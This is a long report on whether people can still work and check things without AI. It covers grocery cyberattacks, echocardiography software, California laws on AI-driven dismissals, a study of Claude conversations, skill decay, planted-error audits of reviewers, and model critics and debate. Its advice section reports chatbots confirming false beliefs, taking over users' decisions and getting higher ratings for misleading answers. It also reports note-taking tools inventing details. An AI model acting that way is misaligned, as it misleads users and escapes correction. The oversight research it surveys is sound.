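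Neither liability nor insurance does much about the shortage of juniors or the loss of shared knowledge. A customer can sue over a wrong decision on her claim, but no one in particular is harmed when a firm stops hiring trainees or a programmer stops posting her solutions. Full liability would give firms some reason to train reviewers, though each would still prefer to hire them from a competitor. A government that wanted more trainees would have to pay for them, or charge the firms that employ experts without training any.

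## Can people still manage without AI in food, medicine, jobs and advice?

A firm that has stopped training juniors can run for years before it finds out what it has lost, and an outage may be the first sign. Unlike the Machine in Forster's story, which stops everywhere and for good, real systems usually come back within days or weeks, but in the meantime people have to do the work some other way. Food companies went through several such outages in 2025. In medicine, researchers have taken software away from doctors and measured how they coped. There is much less evidence from outages or experiments for jobs and personal advice.

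Much of what people depend on is automation that doesn't use AI. A program that sends a shop's orders to a warehouse follows fixed rules, while a system that predicts how many strawberries the shop will sell on Saturday may have learned from past sales. Everyone notices if the ordering program stops, but if the prediction is poor, the shop throws away more fruit and its staff may never ask why. An outage can therefore show whether people can work without a machine, but not whether they would notice it working badly.

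### Food

In June 2025 intruders got into the computers of United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and other grocers. The company took some systems offline and, Cybersecurity Dive reports, went back to processing orders by hand. Fortune (2025) published a photograph of empty shelves in a New York Whole Foods on 10 June. UNFI (2025) said the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping again by 13 June. Electronic ordering and invoicing were back by 26 June, three weeks after the intrusion.

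UNFI expected to lose $350 million to $400 million in sales and to spend another $65 million to $75 million because of a cyberattack, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). About $20 million of that spending went on extra labour, spoiled food and slow manual work.

Cybersecurity Dive puts UNFI's sales for the quarter at $7.7 billion. Without the attack, it would have sold about $8.1 billion in 13 weeks, or $1.9 billion in three. If all the lost sales fell within the three weeks of disruption, UNFI lost roughly a fifth of its normal trade in that time. Some of the remaining four-fifths went through systems that were already working again, so staff working by hand handled less than that. None of these reports suggests that workers had forgotten how to fill an order, and they seem instead to have had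 too few hours to fill them all.

After a cyber attack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) stopped taking orders on its website for more than six weeks, because nobody can run an online shop by hand. Its food halls stayed open, with staff allocating stock manually. Computer Weekly's *M&S profits tumble after cyber attack* reports that this significantly increased waste and marked-down food, and S&P Global (2025) adds that the shops had less food to sell for a time. M&S's food sales still grew 7% in the year to March 2026, while its sales of fashion, home and beauty products fell 7.7%, according to Home of Direct Commerce's *Cyber attack fails to dent M&S appeal*.

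Hackers also attacked the Co-op, another British grocer, which ran some of its systems with pen and paper. According to ITPro, its head of technology said the damage was smaller because the company had spotted the attack quickly and kept its systems separate. Even so, some shelves were empty, and the company put the cost at £206 million. In May, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) halted Peter Green Chilled, a refrigerated transport firm that supplies Aldi, Sainsbury's and Tesco. Shoppers who find an empty shelf can usually go to a rival, but the rival may run short too if it relies on the same lorries.

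UNFI wrote about ordering and invoicing systems and M&S about stock allocation, and neither blamed AI. The attacks therefore show how well food companies manage without their computers in general, not whether a buyer who has followed an AI forecast for five years could still estimate Saturday's demand for strawberries. To learn that, a grocer would have to compare buyers' own estimates with actual sales. It would also help to know what share of grocery orders software now places without anyone looking at them, but the reports on the attacks don't give that figure.

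The attacks hit distributors and shops, so they are weak evidence about farms. A tractor that steers by satellite is ordinary automation, while a sprayer that uses a camera to tell weeds from crops relies on machine learning. In both cases the farmer could usually go back to steering the tractor herself or spraying the whole field. But a farmer who sold her old milking equipment when she bought milking robots cannot milk 300 cows by hand while she waits for an engineer, and the cows need milking every day. How serious this is depends on how many farms still have another way to milk, which a count of robots would not show.

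### Medicine

The use of AI in medicine varies greatly even within one specialty. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) sets out the British Society of Echocardiography's position on AI software for heart ultrasound. It rates each kind of tool from 1 (early research) to 9 (in use in real clinics). Automatic heart measurements, which most up-to-date machines offer, scored 9, as did software that helps the operator get a good image. Language models that draft the report scored only 1 or 2. The paper describes adoption across clinics as "limited and uneven" and says clinicians should keep the final decision.

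Clinicians can check these measurements only roughly. One common measurement is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which human readers' results varied by up to 14% either way. If the software measures 55% and the clinician measures 48%, the difference alone does not show which is wrong. Software can make the results more consistent, which matters for cancer patients because a misjudged reading may delay their chemotherapy. Clinicians can go back to measuring manually, but the results could be less reliable.

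Guidance software raises a different problem, because it lets people with little training take usable pictures of the heart. A remote clinic could use it to offer these scans for the first time, but its staff may not recognise a poor image even while the software works, and could not scan at all if it failed. A failure would leave patients there no worse off than before the clinic had the software, unless a nearby hospital had meanwhile closed its own service because the clinic could do the work.

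Doctors who lose their AI software can probably manage if they have kept doing the whole examination themselves, as the Norwegian colonoscopy doctors had. A hospital where AI has taken over the examination cannot expect its doctors to go back to working without it as easily.

Programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes are an intermediate case. The clinician was in the room, so she is well placed to correct the notes. But van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews in which these programs left things out, attributed statements to the wrong person or made up details, and none was consistently free of errors. Omissions are the hardest for her to catch. She could go back to writing her own notes, which would take some extra time each day. Van Zyl also warns of vendor lock-in, in which leaving a supplier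 becomes so expensive that a practice stays with a product it no longer wants.

Utah has a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. Renewals seem easy to hand over because a doctor has already chosen the drug and most decisions are routine, but a renewal may also be the only time anyone asks a patient about a new symptom or notices a drug interaction. Judging such a pilot requires knowing how many renewals clinicians review afterwards and how many of those were unsafe. A high rate of agreement with doctors would not show that the AI's renewals are safe if the doctors also renew by habit. If a pilot ends while it is small, patients can return to their clinics, but that becomes harder once the clinics have given those patients' appointments to others.

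California is more cautious. Under AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The rule does not cover a patient who describes her symptoms to a chatbot at home, and no clinician checks the answer unless she takes it to one. There is also no figure for how many people act on a chatbot's medical advice without seeing a clinician.

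### Jobs

Employers use software to sort applications, plan shifts, score performance and choose whom to dismiss, but it is unclear how much they leave to it. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a figure from the trade site HR Dive that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide which employees to cut. That figure could include both managers who asked a chatbot to tidy up their own list and managers who adopted a list the software had produced. Engadget also mentions a complaint by Meta employees that biased AI tools had disproportionately selected people who took medical leave.

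California's new law on dismissals, SB 947, applies from 1 July 2027. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, a press release by the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, it would be the first of its kind in the United States. The law covers any system that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces human judgement (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). This includes some automation simpler than AI, but not calculators or databases.

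An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

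The law does not define "primarily", so an employer may argue that a manager's impression counted for more than the score. But this is harder to argue because, once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

A more serious weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data the system used. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent when she was on protected leave. A reviewer who opens her personnel file will see the leave, but one who looks only at the timecards will see the same absences as the software and agree with it. The law also does not set how much time or training reviewers need, or require them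 to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes a manager four hours at $75 an hour, it costs $300. An employer who cared only about the penalty would then do the review only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 60%. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue for damages and legal fees, which makes carelessness more expensive, but how often they will sue is unknown.

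Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

The narrower law regulates firing, the decision that people could most easily take back from software. In an invented example, a company that dismisses 20 people and spends four hours on each needs 80 hours of a manager's time. If it receives 2,000 applications for one job and spends six minutes on each, it needs 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. A company used to software sorting its applications would have to read fewer of them or hire more recruiters if it switched the software off. It could more easily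 stop using software to choose whom to fire, but a person it has already fired by mistake may lose her home or health insurance before anyone corrects the error.

Firm evidence of what happens when such systems fail is hard to find. The customer-service workers whose software broke down managed well enough without its suggestions, but they had been writing to customers all along. A shop manager who has always relied on software to plan shifts might find it harder to plan them without it.

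### Advice

People ask chatbots for advice on a very large scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The paper also examines 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work.

Most of those conversations were about work or study. Anthropic reports that about 40% involved software development, 38% education and careers, and 26% business and finance (a conversation can fall into more than one group). Relationships, health and social questions each made up less than about 8%. Van Zyl repeats a claim that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI in 2025. Claude's users may be unusually technical, so neither source shows what people ask chatbots in general.

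Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. They do not count every lost skill as a harm. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still knows where she is and goes where she wants. The problem begins when people hand over the judgement they need to know what is true or what they want.

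One of Anthropic's models removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, Claude might confirm someone's belief in a government plot, call their partner "toxic", or write all of their romantic messages and tell them when to send each one. The table gives the approximate rates.

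| Risk in the conversation | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Moral judgements handed to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against the user's own values | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate and severe cases together make up at most about 2% of conversations. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the severe risk of false beliefs alone would arise in about 76,000 of them.

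Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation on its own and could not follow one person over time, so they could not tell how many people had a problem. Someone who talks to Claude ten times a week has 520 conversations a year. If the severe risk of false beliefs were spread randomly across conversations, about a third of such people would encounter it at least once a year. If a small number of people account for most cases, which seems more likely, the share could be well below 1%.

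The severe rates are also less certain than the overall pattern. In a test against human ratings, the model's rating was within one level of the human's in over 95% of cases, but a moderate case that the model called severe would still count as a match. If it wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of false belief as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe cases in the table. Harm could also be undercounted, because the researchers saw signs of it only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who regretted a message the next morning may never have told Claude.

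Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with Claude that carried a moderate or severe risk of leading them to false beliefs, judgements that were not their own, or actions against their values. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had taken on such a judgement or acted against their values. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote said they regretted it and felt the words were not their own. But users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average.

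On personal questions, the user is usually the only person who checks the answer, and a satisfied user may have been misled. The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, a company that trained its chatbot only to please users would risk rewarding misleading answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a decision. A preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people would prefer, chose among many possible replies. Anthropic had also trained it to favor honest and harmless replies, so its choices did not increase the share of replies that took over the decision, but they did not reduce it either.

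In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people were relying on Claude more, were more willing to discuss their troubles, or were rating different kinds of conversations.

We mostly don't know what happens to people who depend on a chatbot when they lose access to it. Claude's message limits act as small outages, and they distressed some heavily dependent users. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, users had no other support to fall back on, because family, friends or therapists were absent or the users had rejected them. Many may have turned to Claude because they were already alone, so the chatbot may not have caused their isolation. Severe dependence appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

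Outside checks on chatbots are only beginning. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* mentions another California law from September 2026 that requires chatbot operators to assess risks before releasing a product. An assessment might show that a chatbot tends to flatter people, but it can't correct the advice the chatbot gives one person about her marriage.

### How small steps add up

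Suppose a restaurant chain has ten branches, and the manager of each spends four hours a week planning shifts. The chain buys software that does it in minutes, and the managers accept its plans because they are usually fine. At this point, any of them could still go back to planning shifts by hand the next week.

The chain then notices that its managers have time to spare and keeps only four. If the software fails, each of the four has to do ten of the 40 hours of planning, on top of a job that has already grown. Later the chain stops taking requests for days off by telephone or on paper, so the software holds the only record of who can work when. New managers have never planned shifts themselves. By then, going back to planning shifts by hand would require more managers, new records and some training, although no single decision looked dangerous when the chain made it.

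Competition makes it harder for a chain to stop along the way. A rival that keeps ten managers has higher costs and must charge more or earn less. If its software never fails while it keeps them, it gets nothing in return. *Manna* describes this pressure in fiction, and the UNFI attack gives a sense of the real sums. Suppose better preparation for manual work would have saved UNFI $35 million, about half of its direct costs, and that such an attack comes once in 25 years. The preparation is then worth $1.4 million a year to the company, and spending more would lose it money. This calculation leaves out the harm to shoppers who found empty shelves. Insurance can reduce the incentive further. M&S had £101.6 million of costs from the attack on it in the first half of its financial year, and insurance paid £100 million.

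One step also doesn't always lead to the next. Bennett and colleagues note that many British heart clinics have automatic measurement but still book patients in for 45 to 60 minutes. Staff at these clinics probably still have time to measure by hand. From January 2027, another California law will require employers who make mass layoffs largely because of automation to report how many jobs they are cutting, where, and which tasks the technology will do. The state will publish summaries, but these won't show whether the remaining staff can still do the work.

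Sharma and colleagues think competition could also change whose judgement counts, long before AI replaces anyone. A person who lets a chatbot decide what a report should argue can produce more reports than a colleague who decides for herself. If employers reward the faster worker, more and more work will express views that nobody holds. Their data do not test this conjecture, since most of the cases they found concerned private life.

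### How hard it would be to go back

The answer varies as much within each area as between areas. For each kind of reliance on AI, the table gives a judgement and the statistic that would most help to test it.

| Kind of reliance | Could people go back? | Most useful missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering and distributing food | Yes for a few weeks, with shortages and waste; nobody has tested it for months | Share of orders that no person looks at |
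| Farm machines that do daily work | Only where the farm has kept other equipment or can borrow it | Number of farms with another way to do the work |
| Medical software that marks or measures | Mostly yes, while staff still do the whole examination | Number of clinics where nobody can work without it |
| Choosing whom to dismiss | Yes for the employer, but often not for someone wrongly dismissed | Share of the software's choices that reviewers reject |
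| Sorting job applications | Only by reading fewer applications or hiring more staff | Hours that employers still spend reading them |
| Personal advice from chatbots | Yes for most users; doubtful for isolated people who depend on it | Number of people, not conversations, with severe dependence |

The judgement on food is the most open to dispute. UNFI and M&S recovered because specialists restored their computers, and they had to improvise only until then. Customers could also use other wholesalers and shops that were still working. A failure that hit many companies at once, or lasted for months, would be a much harder test, and we cannot tell from the 2025 attacks how it would end.

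## Can practice, design and law keep people able to check?

The food companies had to work by hand for only a few weeks, while specialists restored their computers. Someone who checks a machine has to be ready every working day, however rarely it fails. Many human-factors engineers and regulators think organisations can keep people ready. They accept that attention and skill tend to decline when people work with reliable machines, but they blame how organisations arrange the work, which organisations can change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which warns that overseeing AI agents degrades the people who do it, makes the same argument and lists more than twenty remedies. It tests none of them, so the evidence has to come from cockpits, clinics and laboratory trials.

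### Regular work without the machine

American airline pilots must fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training, such as recovering from a stall and taking off with a simulated engine failure. On passenger flights, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only gives advice about hand flying. According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. It recommends that airlines encourage them to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps whole flights. The captain should decide case by case, based on factors such as weather, traffic and tiredness. The FAA also warns against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports the number.

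The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual practice but calls for airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it with passengers aboard. These recommendations are not mandatory either, and European airlines' policies differ widely. Some require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, says office workers should practise without AI just as pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot". Pilots must do so in training, but on ordinary flights it depends largely on the airline.

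Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand without the computer's guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school. But the study did not test whether extra practice improved pilots' flying, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways.

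Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, trained 38 beginners to keep a simulated aircraft level and retested them after two to six months without practice. Their skill faded quickly at first and then more slowly, and they relearned it faster than they had learned it. Greengrass predicted the same of doctors. A short refresher could therefore restore a skill, but a pilot whose autopilot has just failed has no time for one. Wijlens says that setting a scientific standard for practice would require studies with more people and gaps without practice of up to several years.

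What people practise also matters. The airline pilots whom Casner tested could still control the aircraft by hand but struggled with the thinking that manual flight requires. The FAA reports a similar pattern in accidents and incidents, where it relates pilots' errors in unusual situations to weak cognitive skills. It says familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill and suggests unexpected ones, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids. For similar practice, a radiologist would read difficult scans without the software, since routine ones would teach her little about catching its mistakes.

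Practising without AI on real patients can harm them. In trials, colonoscopy software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found growths by about eight percentage points. If that figure holds for a doctor who examines 100 of her 1,000 patients a year without the software, she will miss growths in about eight people that she would have found with it. A radiologist can avoid this harm by practising on old scans with known findings, or by reading each new scan herself before she turns on the software's marks.

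### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept a machine's advice. The simplest kind asks users to record their own decision first. Wrong advice can strongly influence people's judgment. Sánchez reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Good suggestions may have raised the higher figures, so the gap may exaggerate the harm done by bad ones.

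*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues, 2021) tested, on 199 people, three designs meant to make users think about an AI's advice before accepting it. People using these designs over-relied on the AI less often than people who simply saw its advice with an explanation. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the designs may do least for the people who most need them.

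Later trials have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, for example when doctors see so many alerts that they stop reading them.

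Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on office work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the five. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

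People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted them most often. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so none of the prompts did significantly better than having no prompt. In the paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions were less likely to judge drafts accurately than people who had no prompt. But in that analysis people also judged the faulty drafts more accurately than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, possibly because it counted wrong answers as right ones. If so, the analysis would favour the assumptions prompt over no prompt, but as published it can't settle whether the prompt works.

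Forcing may also fail because it treats the wrong problem. A pause could help someone who starts from the AI's answer and doesn't adjust it enough. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, discusses a study that gave people more time for this reason. He points out that researchers see only whether a person disagrees with the AI. Someone who agrees may have failed to adjust, or may have a policy of following the AI unless there is a clear reason not to. Extra time would do little to change that policy.

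A radiologist who reads the whole scan before seeing the software's marks keeps practising the skill she needs to check them, a benefit that short trials cannot measure. But this method saves her no time, so a hospital that bought the software for speed could use it on only a sample of scans and still work faster.

### Explanations

When a machine explains its answers, people may trust a wrong answer more, though many designers prefer explanations because they don't interrupt anyone. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that people given explanations sometimes accept incorrect recommendations more often, and *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this happens because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine the explanation itself.

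In five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If an AI explains its solution to a maze by drawing a line from the entrance to the exit, anyone can check it in seconds. A bank's reviewer can't so easily check a paragraph on why a loan applicant seems reliable. A link from the income figure in the report to the line of the tax return it came from would let her check that figure in seconds, though it would not show her a debt that the report had left out.

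People often dislike designs that make them think. Ghosh and colleagues say that users in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In their own experiment, people rated the "what if" question as more helpful, although those who answered it accepted the most faulty drafts. A software company that follows its customers' ratings will tend to remove the better prompts. An employer can insist on keeping them, but staff may click through them without thinking.

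### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

An organisation that wants to know whether any of these remedies works has to measure its reviewers' catch rate. It can do this by planting known errors in the machine's output, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls canaries. Suppose a bank plants 100 errors in loan files written by AI, and a reviewer catches 60. Her estimated catch rate *c* is 60%. For *n* planted errors, the usual 95% margin is

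margin = 1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*),

which comes to about 0.096 here. Her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Estimated catch rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

With 20 errors, the test can hardly tell a good reviewer from a poor one. Even with 100, a colleague who caught 50 might be just as good, because the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 14 points, so one test is a poor basis for anyone's bonus. A bank can get a more precise figure by pooling results across a team, and it needs only the team's figure to estimate how many errors reach its customers.

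The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors nobody found. In an earlier example, reviewers flagged 40 real errors a month, and their manager could not tell how many they had missed. If she plants 100 errors and they catch 40, their catch rate is 0.4. She can then divide the 40 real errors they flagged by 0.4 and estimate that there were about 100, of which about 60 got through. Given the margin of error on the catch rate, the total could be from about 80 to 130.

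Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of crude errors and 30% of plausible ones, and real errors are split evenly between the two. The true catch rate is 60%, but a bank that plants only crude errors will measure 90%. The bank also has to plant omissions, by deleting a true statement from some files, because people who catch false statements may still overlook missing information. It can plant only errors that its experts know how to make, so the test will not reveal a kind of AI mistake that no expert recognises.

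The bank must keep reviewers from recognising the planted files and must remove any errors they miss before a customer receives the documents. Repeating the test with a warning would help show whether reviewers missed errors through inattention or lack of skill.

Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney would also ask reviewers how confident they are before and after each check, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also consider signals that are easier to collect, such as reviewers taking less time or disagreeing with the AI less often, but both would also happen if the AI got better.

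They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge employees. Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it, also applies. Reviewers might learn to look for errors that resemble the planted ones and neglect everything else. Neither Coney nor Mitchell and colleagues report a trial showing that people catch more real errors when their employer plants false ones.

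### Rotation and lighter loads

Coney recommends moving review work between teams, naming a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for missed errors, and sometimes bringing in outside experts, who are less used to the system. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and shifts. They would also move people between versions of the same task with and without AI, which gives them practice as well as a change. Rotation is easier with separate loan files or scans than with continuous work, where someone who takes over supervision of an AI agent halfway through a task has to find out what it has already done.

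None of this helps if there is too much to review. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. If a proper check took three minutes, they had time for about seven.

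Participants preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to misjudge. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep people motivated, but nothing suggests that the AI makes most of its mistakes on those tests. Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the work but did not report how many grading errors they found with each approach.

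An organisation that limits how much its staff must check has to say openly which outputs nobody will check. It could check a random sample, which shows how often the AI is wrong, or the riskiest cases, which should catch more errors. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an output not benefit from the approval, and that employers drop targets that reward speed. These changes cost money, and a firm that pays for little of the harm from uncaught errors may decide against them.

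### What European law requires

The law can make firms keep a check they would otherwise drop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some of those used in medicine and hiring. It requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or disregard it. It also says they should stay alert to "automation bias". These duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

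Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, such as refusing them a loan. The World Economic Forum article explains that regulators do not accept a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

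A firm has a strong reason to call its review meaningful, because the decision then no longer counts as solely automated and the restriction does not apply. A regulator can easily check that the reviewer has a button for overruling the software, but it is harder to check whether she can tell when to press it. The same article argues that a law can guarantee that people are able to intervene, but not that they have the judgement to do it well. It calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override a system, and a test with planted errors could supply that evidence. Regulators would still have to choose the minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch. Catching 60% might be enough for a system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases and far too low for one that is wrong once in ten.

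### Who benefits from the human in the loop

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight most of them call for, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that often accuses honest claimants of fraud. When the public objects, the agency promises that a caseworker will review every accusation. The objections die down, but the caseworker has three minutes per file and nearly always agrees with the software. Without the promise, the agency might have had to fix the software or abandon it.

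One reply to Green is that his argument applies to bad oversight, and the law can require better oversight. The evidence on forced pauses and explanations gives this reply only modest support, since remedies that seemed promising in one trial have failed in others. A stronger reply is that oversight need not depend on the person who reviews each case. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. People in the first correct single outputs, people in the second watch the system's results over time and can have it retrained, and people in the third enforce laws and contracts. Someone who looks at 200 dismissals together may notice that the software keeps choosing people who took medical leave, a pattern that a manager reviewing one dismissal might miss.

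Gaube and colleagues, citing Green, accept that effective oversight is sometimes impossible. Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan. In the welfare example, the agency would have to plant false accusations among the files and publish the share that caseworkers caught before it could use the software on real claimants. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, but the delay is easier to justify for software that can take away a family's income than for software that sorts an agency's post.

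In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, while the system and its makers escape blame. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish also points to the automation, which had left them with little practice in flying by hand and then returned the aircraft to them without warning.

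Naming a responsible person may make her take more care, as its defenders usually argue, but threatening a reviewer does not make her better at finding errors. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a heavier penalty made a poor checker check, but she still caught only about one error in nine. Defenders add that naming someone gives victims a person to hold to account, but victims can also hold the firm to account, and it has more money to compensate them.

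It can still be fair to blame a reviewer who had what she needed and ignored an obvious error. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can weaken, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. The employer largely decides whether she meets the first three, because it sets her authority, training, workload and hours. If it gives her 15 seconds per file, it should bear most of the blame for the errors she misses.

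## Can machines check other machines for us?

A reviewer with 15 seconds per file could get through more files if a machine did part of the checking. Machine help might also let people judge work they could not have produced, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, someone working by hand might have to try dividing by two dozen primes. Given a machine's answer of 89 and 97, they could confirm it with a single multiplication.

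She still has to know how to multiply, which nobody in Asimov's story could do until Aub worked out how. Many checks are harder. To find out whether software has missed a bleed, a radiologist must read the whole scan. Researchers have tried three ways of using machines to make hard checks easier: model critics, debates between models, and formal proof.

### A model that points out flaws

A model critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work. If one model writes a computer program, the critic lists possible faults, with the location of each and a reason for flagging it. A person then checks whether each fault is real, which means testing a few specific claims instead of searching every line.

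In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries, and those who saw critiques written by a model found about 50% more. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model to find errors in code, partly using programs in which people had planted errors. On errors that a model had made by itself, reviewers preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but the critic also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. People working with the critic caught about as many real errors as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

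A critic's false alarms waste a reviewer's time, and she will spoil correct work if she believes them. She can at least investigate a false alarm, but she has nothing to investigate when the critic misses a fault, as when the aid in Skitka's simulator failed to flag events.

### Two models argue before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using one model to expose what another hides. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, taking turns and responding to each other, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. If developers train the models to win, a model that lies risks having its opponent point out the lie. The method depends on it being easier to refute a lie than to tell one convincingly.

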